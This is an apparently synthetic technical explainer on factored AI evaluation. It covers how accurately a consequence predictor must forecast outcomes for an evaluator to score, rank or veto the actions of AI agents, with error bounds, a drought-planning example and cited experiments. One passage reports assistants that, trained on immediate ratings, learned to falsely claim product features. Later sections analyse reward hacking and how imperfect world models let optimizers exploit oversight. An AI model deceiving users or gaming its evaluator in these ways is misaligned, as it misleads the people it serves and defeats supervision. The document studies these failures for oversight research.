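# How accurately an AI evaluator must predict consequences to score, rank or veto actions

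## Splitting evaluation into prediction and scoring

An AI evaluator judges what another AI system proposes to do. It may score a proposal, rank several, or block one. Developers use evaluators to supervise AI agents (programs that act on their own by running code, calling tools or controlling machines) and to produce the ratings these agents learn from.

Some evaluators look at an action and return a verdict directly. Factored evaluation takes two steps instead: predict what the action would cause, then score the predicted outcomes. In symbols, the value of an action *a* is

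V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. A component called the consequence predictor, or predictor for short, supplies P(o | a), the probability of each outcome if the system takes action *a* in its present situation. An outcome scorer, for example a language model, supplies U(o), a number for how good or bad that outcome is. The usual form of a predictor is a world model, a learned model of how a situation changes when someone acts on it.

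The formula comes from expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to negotiation. Suppose a buyer would accept a price of $90 with probability 0.6 and a price of $80 with probability 0.9. The seller's expected revenue is 0.6 × $90 = $54 at the higher price and 0.9 × $80 = $72 at the lower one, so the seller should ask for $80. A predictor that returned only the most likely outcome would predict acceptance at both prices, and the seller would ask for $90. When Pham and colleagues limited their own predictor to its most likely response, the main measure of success fell in all five simulated environments. In the marketplace environment, the customer's average utility fell from 273 to 244.

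Agent builders also use the split to improve performance. In *Seer* (2026), a design for agents that do online research, one model simulates what a tool would return and another estimates how useful the result would be for finishing the task. The simulator takes only the tool call as input, so different agents can share the same simulator.

### Why the split appeals

The main attraction of the split is that language models already do one half of the job, scoring, fairly well. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, long thought it would be hard to write down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would, because human values are complex. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argued that GPT-4 was on course to solve this problem about as well as a human would, since it usually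 gives a sensible judgment of an outcome described to it. In Barnett's summary, which he admits is rough, MIRI replied that the hard part had always been making an AI care about such a function. This is a serious objection to the idea that alignment is nearly solved, but it matters less for an evaluator, whose scorer only has to answer honestly when asked.

Later measurements mostly support Barnett on the narrow point. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of human annotators and seven language models on 500 short moral cases. The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of the cases. A hundred of the cases ask which of two options is better for overall welfare, which is close to what an outcome scorer does, and the same models scored 88 to 92 percent on these. Pairs of human annotators agreed with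 each other 88 percent of the time, though this comparison slightly favors the models because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. The stated reasons diverged more than the verdicts did. Humans and models overlapped less in the moral principles they cited than humans did among themselves, so agreement on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Other results support the same conclusion but are noisier. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models rated the character of people who either disclosed something or kept silent, and their average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with human ones. With only four conditions, correlations that high are not hard to reach. Models do less well on dilemmas, siding with the human vote in 62 to 88 percent of cases on the 100 dilemmas in *Moral Safety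 in LLMs* (2026). Stating the consequences in the prompt did not obviously help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with one set of votes 77 percent of the time when the consequences were included and 79 percent when they were not.

If an evaluator scores outcomes reasonably well, much of the remaining difficulty is predicting which outcome will follow. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that reads a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without written reasoning. In one set of games, the best of three moves depended on what a rational opponent would do, and the move with the highest average payoff was wrong. Jev alone chose correctly 33 percent of the time, which is chance. When code added the opponent's move to the input, Jev chose correctly 98 percent of the time. When asked for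 the opponent's move in a separate call, Jev predicted it correctly in 90 percent of games, and with that prediction added to the input, it chose correctly 94 percent of the time.

The gain also appeared in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Jev solved 42 of 134 games alone and 116 when code first tried every available command in a copy of the game and wrote the result beside each option. A crude word-matching rule with the same lookahead solved only 18, so the added information alone does not explain the improvement. Only one model was tested, and the lookahead relied on an exact copy of the environment, which real agents seldom have. Even a competent scorer passes the predictor's mistakes on to the decision. In games against an opponent, when Jev's own forecast of the opponent was wrong, it still chose the best reply to that forecast in 24 of 26 calls.

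Safety tests show a similar gap between judging a stated harm and foreseeing an unstated one. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired innocent-sounding requests with images containing a detail that made the request dangerous. GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, missed the hazard in 34.5 percent of cases. When the researchers rewrote the requests with openly malicious intent, it missed 1.5 percent. They had selected cases on which leading models fail, so the first figure overstates how often models miss such hazards in general, and the gap is probably overstated too. A written safety policy for each type of hazard reduced GPT-5.1's failures to 7.7 percent, which suggests that the model fails partly because it doesn't look ahead unless something prompts it to.

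Incentives provide another argument for the split. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people rate an answer before they know what will come of it, so their rating depends on a forecast that the chatbot can influence. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *foresight value* of a conversation (expected utility given what the person believes after it) from its *hindsight value* (expected utility given what a world model predicts). The chatbot's words can distort the foresight value, but they need not affect the hindsight value if the world model does not take them as input.

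Liang and colleagues then trained shopping assistants both ways. A simulated customer's true utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training but true utility fell below zero, because the assistant learned to claim features that the products did not have. When the evaluator saw a simulated outcome before rating, both measures rose and utility ended positive. Results were similar in a study with human participants. However, the predictor's task was easy, because it only had to establish whether a product in a small catalogue met a stated requirement.

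### Accuracy depends on the use

How good, then, do the predictions have to be? Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that the question has no answer until someone says what the predictions are for. They distinguish six uses of a world model, each with its own requirements. (A policy, in this vocabulary, is a rule that selects actions.)

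| Use | What the world model mainly has to get right |
|---|---|
| Prediction for its own sake | Realistic appearance, correct meaning, plausible physics |
| Policy evaluation | The order of the policies, and values that match real results |
| Planning | How outcomes change with the action, over a long horizon |
| Policy optimization | Resistance to exploitation by the optimizer, behavior in unfamiliar situations, knowledge of its own uncertainty |
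| Synthetic data | Whether the generated experience improves later learning |
| Representation | Useful abstractions, whether or not they can produce a picture |

The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the model predicts. A world model may do well in one row and badly in another. Yu and colleagues imagine a video model that produces beautiful footage of a robot hand but shows the same smooth grasp whatever command the hand receives. A second model produces blurry textures but correctly predicts whether the hand will touch the object. Only the second is useful for choosing a command. They also cite WorldArena, a benchmark of real models in which the ranking by visual quality differed from the ranking by usefulness. The general reason, from the theory of value equivalence, is that prediction errors do no harm if they don't change a relevant value.

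They therefore ask developers to declare a "decision contract" for each model, stating its tasks, class of policies, form of actions, horizon and use. Most published work does not meet this standard. Of roughly forty studies that make claims about decisions, only about a dozen checked whether the model ranks policies correctly.

Whenever predictions are used to choose an action, the predictor must estimate what would happen if the system took that action, which can differ from what has usually followed it in past records. Water rationing, for example, tends to come before shortages because utilities ration when reservoirs are already low. A predictor that had learned only this correlation would treat the shortage as a harm caused by rationing.

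### Three demands on an evaluator

For an evaluator that judges proposed actions, the uses reduce to three demands. Write V̂(a) for the evaluator's estimate of the true value V(a).

Full scoring requires V̂(a) to be within some tolerance ε of V(a) for every action a. The predictor must then supply a probability for every outcome that contributes noticeably to the sum. An outcome's contribution is its probability times its value, so an outcome that almost never happens still counts if it is bad enough.

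Ranking only requires V̂ to put the candidate actions in the right order, or at least to put a nearly best action first. The predictor therefore has to get the differences between actions right. An error that shifts every candidate by the same amount, such as a forecast of too little rain that lowers each plan's score by five points, doesn't change the ranking. Closer estimates can even lead to worse choices. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two actions truly worth 80 and 100. Estimates of 150 and 200 would be far off but pick the right action, while estimates of 95 and 90 would be much closer but pick the wrong one.

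A veto rejects an action if its estimated probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. A catastrophe here is an outcome so severe and irreversible that the evaluator should exclude it whatever the benefits. The predictor has to supply one probability per action, and the decision depends only on whether that probability exceeds the threshold. David Dalrymple and colleagues use a predictor in this way in their design, which combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier.

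Ordinary training may leave out even this one number. Pham and colleagues built their predictor's training targets from fifty simulated continuations of each action, so the probabilities come in steps of 0.02. An event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from about 95 percent of such sets of fifty, and its target would then be zero. Their system filters out candidates with high predicted costs, but they warn that the filter works on expected values and is not a safety mechanism. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between what suffices for a task and what suffices for safety. A model that predicts reward can represent two situations identically even when they differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

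### Four plans for a drought

A small example shows how the three demands differ. In a drought, an AI system proposes four plans to a water utility. Plan A changes nothing and is worth 0 points. Plan B is worth 10 and plan C 12. Plan D brings a benefit of 20 but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a mass poisoning worth −100,000. That risk lowers D's expected value by 100 points, to about −80.

Suppose the scorer is perfect, so every error comes from the predictor. The predictor is slightly off about B and C, and it puts the risk of poisoning under D at 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true risk. This reduces the expected harm from poisoning from 100 points to 10.

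| Plan | True value | Estimated value | True risk of poisoning | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| B | 10 | 11 | none | none |
| C | 12 | 9 | none | none |
| D | about −80 | about +10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

This fails as full scoring. The estimates for B and C are off by 1 and 3 points, but the estimate for D is off by 90 and has the wrong sign.

It does tolerably well as a ranking. The evaluator picks B, and the utility loses 2 points compared with C. The choice was close, however, with D in second place, one point behind.

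A veto with a threshold of 1 in 20,000 correctly rejects D. The evaluator underestimates D's risk tenfold, but its estimate of 1 in 10,000 is still above the threshold. The veto lets A, B and C through, so it doesn't help choose among them.

If the predictor instead puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from the poisoning falls to 1 point, D scores about 19 and ranks first, and the veto passes it. The utility ends up with a plan worth −80 when it could have had one worth 12. If the other estimates stay the same, the ranking wrongly puts D first once the estimated risk drops below about 1 in 11,000, and the veto wrongly passes it at 1 in 20,000.

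## Scoring outcomes in full

Full scoring requires the most accuracy from a predictor, especially when plans are long. Each plan in the drought example led directly to an outcome, but most proposals unfold over many steps. A predictor usually predicts one step, treats that prediction as the new situation, and repeats until it reaches the horizon. An early mistake can therefore spoil every later prediction.

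### From errors per step to errors in value

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, worked out how fast such mistakes add up. They studied how a program can learn to act well in an unfamiliar environment, and needed to know how accurate its model must be before it can rely on plans made with that model. By their "simulation lemma", the model's estimate of a policy's total reward is accurate if every transition probability and reward in the model is accurate enough. The precision needed grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of steps and situations.

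Later versions of the lemma are simpler to state. Suppose a plan lasts H steps, each step earns a reward between 0 and R, and the scorer knows the rewards exactly. Let *e* be the predictor's error per step, which is the largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of any event at the next step (the total variation distance), when the predictor starts from the correct current situation. If e = 0.01, none of these probabilities is off by more than one percentage point.

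Now run the true course of events and the predicted course side by side from the same starting point. One can pair them so that they diverge with probability at most *e* at each step. The first reward is the same in both. Before the second reward the two courses have had one chance to diverge, before the third they have had two, and after *t* steps they differ with probability at most *te*. Once they differ, the predicted reward can be wrong by as much as R, so the expected error in that reward is at most *teR*. Adding up all H rewards gives

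|V̂ − V| ≤ (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) × e × R = H(H − 1)Re/2

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove the lemma in this form in *Dual-Frontier*. If e = 0.01 and R = 1, the error is at most 45 × 0.01 = 0.45 points out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, and at most 4,950 × 0.01 = 49.5 points out of 100 over 100 steps. Making the horizon ten times as long multiplies the bound by 110, raising it from 4.5 percent of the maximum score to almost half.

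Over 1,000 steps the formula gives 4,995 points, when only 1,000 are possible, because it counts courses as diverging again after they have diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct this by tracking the probability that the courses have not yet diverged, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after *t* steps. With R = 1 the bound becomes H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e.

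| Horizon (and maximum total) | Simple bound at e = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound at e = 0.01 | Per-step error that keeps the simple bound at 5 percent of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 | 0.00010 |

A developer would use the last column. The predictor's error per step must be inversely proportional to the horizon to keep the value error at a fixed share of the total, and inversely proportional to the square of the horizon to keep it at a fixed number of points.

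Many evaluators score only the final outcome, so their error grows more slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search for better machine-learning programs and are judged only on the finished program's score. It shows that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the value error is at most H × e plus the scorer's own error. With e = 0.01, the predictor contributes at most 0.10 over 10 steps. Over 100 steps this limit rises to 1, the whole scale, or to 0.63 with Lobel and Parr's correction.

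Over a long horizon, the scorer's error matters much less than the predictor's. A scorer that scores only the final outcome adds its error once, and one that scores every step adds error in proportion to H. Over 100 steps, a scorer that is off by 0.01 points per step adds at most 1 point of error, while a predictor with e = 0.01 can add dozens.

### When errors cancel

These bounds describe the worst case, which is easy to construct. For example, a pump that never breaks earns one point for every day it works, but the predictor wrongly gives it a 1 percent chance each day of breaking for good. Over 100 days it predicts 63.4 points instead of 100, so the error is the full 36.6. Lobel and Parr use examples of this kind to show how large the error can get, as do Zhu and colleagues.

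The error in this example is so large because every mistake lowers the estimate and none can be undone. Suppose instead that someone always repairs a broken pump by the next day, both in reality and in the predictor's model. The predictor still gives a working pump a false 1 percent chance of breaking, but the error over 100 days falls to about 1 point. So even over the same horizon, full scoring needs far more accurate predictions for plans whose effects persist or spread than for plans whose effects fade.

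Errors can also have opposite signs. Zhu and colleagues derive an exact formula for the value error, which with known rewards is

V − V̂ = Σₜ E[expected later value under the true next step − expected later value under the predicted next step]

The later values here are the predictor's own estimates. The average covers only the situations that the plan actually reaches, so mistakes about other situations don't affect the total. Each term can be positive or negative, so a predictor that overestimates one stage of a plan and underestimates another by the same amount returns the correct total.

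An evaluator should not count on prediction errors averaging out, because a learned predictor's errors often point the same way from one step to the next and so accumulate. Selecting among many candidate plans makes the problem worse, because it favors plans that the predictor happens to overrate.

### Which errors count

A predictor can also be as wrong as possible about the next step and still make no error in value. Zhu and colleagues describe a task in which the next situation has two yes-or-no features, and only the first affects the reward. The predictor gives the right probabilities for the first feature and is always wrong about the second. The situations it predicts therefore never occur, and *e* is 1, its maximum, but the predictor still gives every plan exactly its true value.

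The theory of value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, makes the point exact. It starts from the basic calculation in planning, the Bellman update. Take a policy and a function *v* that assigns a number to every situation. The updated value of a situation *s* is

E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A model therefore needs to be right only about what the policies and the scorer use.

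Suppose there are ten possible situations and four actions. For each of the 40 combinations, a complete model gives the probabilities of ten next situations. Because these sum to one, only nine are free, so the model has 360 free numbers in all. If the evaluator applies only one scoring function to the next situation, the predictor only has to get the expected score right for each combination. That fixes 40 of the 360 numbers and leaves 320 free. Each further function fixes another 40, unless it is a weighted sum of the earlier ones and a constant. With nine such functions, all 360 are fixed, so the predictor must get every probability right.

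Being free to ignore irrelevant detail is useful because predictors have limited capacity, and modelling that detail can make the relevant predictions worse. Grimm and colleagues prove that ordinary training, which selects the model that makes the observed data most probable, can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, two programs succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. The log of each run has one entry for success and ten irrelevant yes-or-no entries, which are "yes" 10 percent of the time for the first program and 90 percent for the second. A crude predictor can learn only one rate per program. Fitted to the whole log, it estimates 0.16 for the better program and 0.85 for the worse one. Fitted to the success entry alone, it would estimate both success probabilities correctly. Real predictors are far more flexible, but they too learn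 mostly from whatever fills most of their data.

### Do complex values remove the saving?

One might object that value equivalence helps only when the scorer uses simple values, and human values are complex. In the drought, the predictor can ignore the river's fish if the scorer considers only the water supply, but not if it also considers the fish. If the scorer considered health, fairness, trust and everything else people care about, the predictor could ignore very little. The result of Grimm and colleagues seems to make this rigorous, since each added function shrinks the set of models that are good enough, until only the perfect one is left.

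Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, provide some support from another direction. They prove that an agent that does well on a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. An outsider can extract that model by offering the agent either-or goals and seeing which one it pursues. If the best achievable success rate on a goal is *p*, the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ)p on every goal made of up to *n* successive subgoals. The extracted estimate of a transition with true probability P is then off by at most

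√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.5 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.1 for a transition with probability 0.5 and about 0.006 for one with probability 0.001. The second bound is six times the probability itself, so an agent could be this capable without having learned that the rare transition exists. General competence requires an agent to learn how the world usually works, but requires much less knowledge of rare events.

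However, both results are about many goals or many functions, and a complex scorer is still a single function. In the example with 360 free numbers, a scorer fixes 40 of those numbers whether it weighs one feature or a hundred. The set of acceptable models shrinks when one predictor has to serve many scorers, or a scorer that may later change.

In factored evaluation, a predictor can exploit this freedom only if developers train it for a particular scorer. If they build it separately to return a general description of the outcome, it must get right every feature to which the scorer might respond. Sharing one simulator among different agents therefore loses part of the reduction in required accuracy.

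Scoring more features requires more forecasts, but they don't necessarily have to be more precise. Suppose a scorer adds up a hundred yes-or-no features, each worth 1 percent of the scale, and the predicted probability of each is off by 5 percentage points. The error in the score is at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 of the scale, the same maximum as for a single feature worth the whole scale. This doesn't hold when features interact. If a shortage and a heat wave are each tolerable alone but deadly together, the predictor also has to estimate how often they coincide.

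In long plans, each policy has its own value function, so even a single scorer generates a great many functions. With enough of them, the 2020 definition would again require a perfect model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) solved this by weakening the requirement. A model is *proper value equivalent* if it assigns every policy in the set its true value, which is full scoring with a tolerance of zero.

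They prove that many different models can meet this standard even when the set contains every possible policy. A model may predict anything for a part of the situation that never affects the value of any policy, such as the background of an image. Planning in any of these models still yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. This holds even if the model only has to match the values of all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation. Leaving out just one of these policies can void the guarantee, because it may be the best one.

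Even perfect scores don't require a perfect model of the world, because an evaluator only has to predict the features that affect the score, directly or through their later influence on other features. Complex values make more features relevant. Most physical detail is probably still irrelevant to human welfare under any plausible scorer, but the relevant features, such as how people and institutions will react, may well be among the hardest to predict.

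### An experiment with 55 world models

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested whether where a predictor's errors fall matters more than their total size. They built an 8-by-8 grid world divided by a wall with one door. An agent has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side, and the best route takes 11 to 13. Twelve numbers describe each situation. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key (two numbers each), whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six, which have no effect on the task, describe a color, a switch that flips at every step, and the positions of two moving objects.

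The world is small enough that the researchers could calculate the exact value of every situation. Their main planner tried all 256 sequences of four actions in the world model under test and looked up the exact value of each predicted final situation. It then took the first action of the best sequence and planned again from the real situation that followed. In factored evaluation terms, the scorer was perfect, so differences between models came from the predictor.

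Of the 55 models, 48 used the true rules of the world with random noise added to every predicted step. The noise had eight levels on the relevant numbers and six on the irrelevant ones. The other seven models were neural networks trained on recorded moves. For each model, the researchers calculated the *total error*, the squared error averaged over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps. They also calculated the *decision-relevant error*, which counts only the six relevant numbers and weights each by how much changing it alters the situation's value.

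A useful error measure should put the models in the reverse order of their success. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that it does so perfectly, and 0 would mean no relation. Across all 55 models, total error had a correlation of −0.25 with success, and decision-relevant error had −0.84. Among the 48 noisy models alone the figures were −0.32 and −0.98. Four of these show the pattern:

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
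|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Moderate noise on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Heavy noise on irrelevant numbers | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The second and fourth models differ by only 1 percent in total error but by 60 percentage points in success. The third has twelve times the total error of the fourth and still does as well as the true rules.

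Part of this result is true by construction, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The planner doesn't use the six irrelevant numbers, so noise on them cannot reduce its success. The effect of noise on positions is more informative. Success stayed at 97 percent until that noise reached about 0.1 cells per step, then fell to 69 percent at 0.25 and 37 percent at 0.35. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, which removes small errors.

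Success also measures whether choices are good, which requires less than accurate values. The researchers checked value error directly by comparing the exact value of each predicted situation with that of the true one. Value error ranked the 48 noisy models as well as decision-relevant error did, with a correlation of −0.98. In this family of models, errors in the relevant features, errors in value and bad decisions were correlated.

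In a second task, the color also mattered. It determined which of two possible goals was safe and which was a hazard that ended the episode with a penalty. One model had noise on the color, and another had equal noise on the switch, which still had no effect. Both succeeded 97 percent of the time on the original task. On the new task, the model with the noisy color fell to 82 percent, and the agent walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes. The other model stayed at 97 percent, although its total error was slightly higher. This illustrates the argument from complex values. The predictors were the same in both tasks, but errors about the color became harmful once the scorer's values depended on it.

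Noise on relevant numbers did more harm the further ahead the planner looked, as the simulation lemma would suggest. Small position errors that made no difference at one step could put the predicted agent in the wrong cell after four. Noise on irrelevant numbers did no harm at any of the depths tested, which were one, two and four steps.

Decision-relevant error is still an average, so it can be low even when a single mistake makes the agent fail. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on 12,000 randomly chosen moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the true value of the "carrying" number was 1, but the network predicted 0.19. Anything below 0.5 counted as not carrying, so every imagined plan ended at a locked door. The agent wandered on the near side of the wall and failed in every episode. The network's average error on the carrying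 number was 0.070, slightly lower than the 0.080 of a network trained on more balanced data, so only a test of the pickup itself would have revealed the problem.

Neither measure correctly ranked the seven learned models in the main comparison by success. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, which is in the wrong direction, but seven models are too few for the figure to mean much. A network trained to predict only the relevant numbers had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven, 0.011, but succeeded only 4 percent of the time. A network trained on all twelve numbers equally had an error of 0.076 and succeeded 75 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that the first network's predicted futures drifted away from anything in its training data. In theory, a model can predict anything for irrelevant features as long as those predictions don't affect the relevant ones,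 but they easily can when a neural network takes its own output as its next input.

Someone also has to say which features are relevant, though not precisely. In a comparison of 24 noisy models, a plain list of the six relevant numbers worked as well as their exact weights. Estimating relevance from data, by learning a value function and measuring how much each number changed its output, did not work. The estimate put 39 to 42 percent of the weight on numbers that had no effect, and the resulting error measure predicted success no better than total error did.

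Adding the irrelevant color to the original task's list weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45, while leaving out three of the six relevant numbers made no difference. The omission was harmless only because the noise was equally strong on all six numbers, so it could be measured just as well from the other three. In a real evaluator, an omitted feature could be the one that the predictor gets wrong. The researchers could find out what mattered by solving a world of twelve numbers exactly, but nobody can do that for the outcomes that a scorer of human welfare would have to judge.

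## Ranking candidate actions

Often an evaluator doesn't need to know what an action is worth, only which of several actions to take. This demand is weaker than full scoring, but how much weaker depends on what counts as a correct ranking:

- The whole order is right if V̂(a) > V̂(b) for every pair of candidates with V(a) > V(b).
- The best action is right if the candidate with the highest V̂ also has the highest V.
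- The choice is close to the best if the true value of the candidate with the highest V̂ falls short of the highest V by no more than a tolerated amount. This shortfall is the *regret* of the choice.

An evaluator whose rankings train another system must get nearly the whole order right. If an evaluator only picks one action to run, the order among the bad candidates doesn't matter.

### Value errors and the decision gap

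Let a* be the best candidate and â the one with the highest estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within ε of the true value. Then

V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − ε ≥ V̂(a*) − ε ≥ V(a*) − 2ε

The outer steps use the accuracy of the estimates. The middle step holds because no candidate has a higher estimate than â, the evaluator's choice. The regret is therefore at most 2ε. If the decision gap exceeds 2ε, â must be the best action, because every candidate except the best has a regret above 2ε.

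The factor of two is necessary. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one action is worth 2 and another 0, and the predictor estimates both at 1. Each estimate is off by 1, but an evaluator that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 2.

Full scoring with tolerance ε thus guarantees a choice within 2ε of the best, so the simulation lemma's bounds also apply to ranking if they are doubled. In practice, these bounds are often much larger than the actual loss. Suppose the drought-stricken utility considers only plans A, B and C. The decision gap is the 2 points between C and B, so errors below 1 point would guarantee the right choice. The predictor's largest error was 3 points, on C, which gives a regret bound of 6 points, but the utility lost only 2 by choosing B. Adding plan D raises the largest error to 90 points and the bound to 180, but the evaluator still picks B and the utility's loss remains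 2 points.

Ranking all the candidates correctly requires more accuracy than picking the best one, because the gap between every pair must exceed 2ε. If the list also included a plan worth 0.1 points, close to plan A's 0, ranking all the plans correctly would require errors below 0.05 points, while picking C would still require only errors below 1 point.

### Errors shared by all candidates

The bound is so loose because it treats every error as harmful, when a choice depends only on differences. For plans B and C,

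V̂(C) − V̂(B) = [V(C) − V(B)] + [error in C − error in B] = 2 + (−3 − 1) = −2

C is truly better than B by 2 points, but the errors differ by 4 points in B's favor, so B comes out ahead. Now suppose the predictor forecasts far too little rain and underestimates B by 30 points and C by 31. These errors are at least ten times as large, but they differ by only 1 point, so C stays ahead. The error has to affect every candidate about equally, though. If the same forecast left plan A at 0, A would beat both and the utility would do nothing.

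Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, derive the same identity for policies that a learned world model evaluates. They also prove that the regret is at most the error in the predicted difference between the chosen policy and the truly best one. In the drought example, this limits the regret to 4 points, and the huge error on D doesn't affect this limit. Since nobody knows in advance which candidate is best, guaranteeing a limit on regret still requires limiting the error in every comparison with the chosen candidate.

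The analysis also explains when errors should cancel. A mistake that the predictor makes in every situation cancels completely, while one that it makes only in some situations cancels to the extent that both plans pass through those situations equally often. An error about how fast a reservoir refills would mostly cancel between two rationing schemes, but not between rationing and trucking in water.

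Ariq and Ahmad tested how well a world model ranked 45 control policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, over 500 steps. The model put about 98 percent of policy pairs in the right order on the cheetah task and 90 percent on the walking task. Its estimates of the walking returns were poor, ranging only from 25 to 137 when the true returns ranged from 24 to 171. For two walking policies from the same training run, the error in the estimated difference between their returns was about a tenth of the sum of their individual errors, because those errors largely cancelled. The model misordered 4.4 percent of these pairs, compared with 19.1 percent of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On the cheetah task, errors cancelled much less, and no more for related policies than for unrelated ones, so similar candidates do not reliably have errors that cancel.

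Errors shared by all candidate actions cancel exactly only when they are errors in the value assigned to each action. A shared error in the predicted outcomes can still reverse a ranking if it changes some scores more than others. Suppose plan B would leave a reservoir 40 percent full and plan C 30 percent, and the score drops sharply below 25 percent. A predictor that puts both levels 10 points too low pushes only C below that threshold, which can rank C behind B even if C should come first.

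In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much errors shared by all candidate actions matter in practice. For four world models on four simulated tasks, they compared the predicted and actual outcomes of 300 candidate action sequences from each starting point. The shared error made up most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. They then used the true outcomes to correct either the shared error or the error that differed between candidates. In six of the 14, correcting the differing error improved both the order of the candidates and the quality of the top 30 more than correcting the shared error did, although it left more total error. Correcting the shared error did not do detectably better on either measure in any of the 16. In a separate test with a fifth model, the result was the opposite on two tasks. All these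 models score an outcome by its squared distance from a goal, so shifting every prediction by the same amount has the same effect as moving the goal, which can change the ranking.

A developer who wants better choices should therefore reduce the error that remains after allowing for any common shift or rescaling of the scores. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, prove that the regret, measured in the scorer's own units, is at most twice this remaining error. They also compared two cases in which further training cut squared prediction error by 23 percent. In a block-pushing task, the training cut the remaining error by 19 percent and closed 57 percent of the gap between the model's picks and the picks that true outcomes would have given. In a cube-moving task, it cut the remaining error by 3 percent and closed 8 percent of the gap,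 which is within the margin of error of zero. Across 18 cases of further training, the improvement in choices tracked reductions in the remaining error (rank correlation 0.82) more closely than reductions in squared error (0.61).

Averaging several predictors can remove some of this error, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. When Lu and colleagues combined the outputs of three separately trained copies of a model to score candidates, the success rate for pushing the block rose from 89.6 to 92.0 percent. A single copy that searched three times as many candidates reached 89.3 percent. Copies trained by the same method shared most of their errors, though, so adding more of them would probably help less and less.

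### Are reversals unavoidable?

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, give a more pessimistic account of ranking. For safety, they argue, the question is whether a world model ever reverses the true order. They call a model *exploitable*, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

V(π) > V(π′) and V̂(π′) > V̂(π)

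An optimizer that trusts such a model could replace π with π′ and make things worse while its score improves.

Their main theorem is that imperfect models are almost always exploitable when the set of policies is large. A policy may act at random, so it is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation. If the set leaves room to adjust all these probabilities slightly in any direction, every model ranks some worse policy above a better one, unless it orders them all exactly by their true value or gives them all the same value. At each policy, one direction of adjustment raises the true value fastest, and one raises the model's value fastest. If these directions agree everywhere, the model orders the policies correctly. Otherwise, some small step raises the model's value while lowering the true value. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that hardly ever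 act at random, doesn't avoid the problem.

An evaluator usually compares a short list of candidates, and the theorem doesn't cover finite lists. *Reward hacking* is the corresponding problem in which the scorer, rather than the predictor, is imperfect. For that problem, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under mild conditions, every finite list of policies has a useful imperfect scorer that never reverses the true ranking of a pair. This scorer differs from the true one only about which policies are tied. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same conditions don't guarantee a useful imperfect predictor that never reverses a pair.

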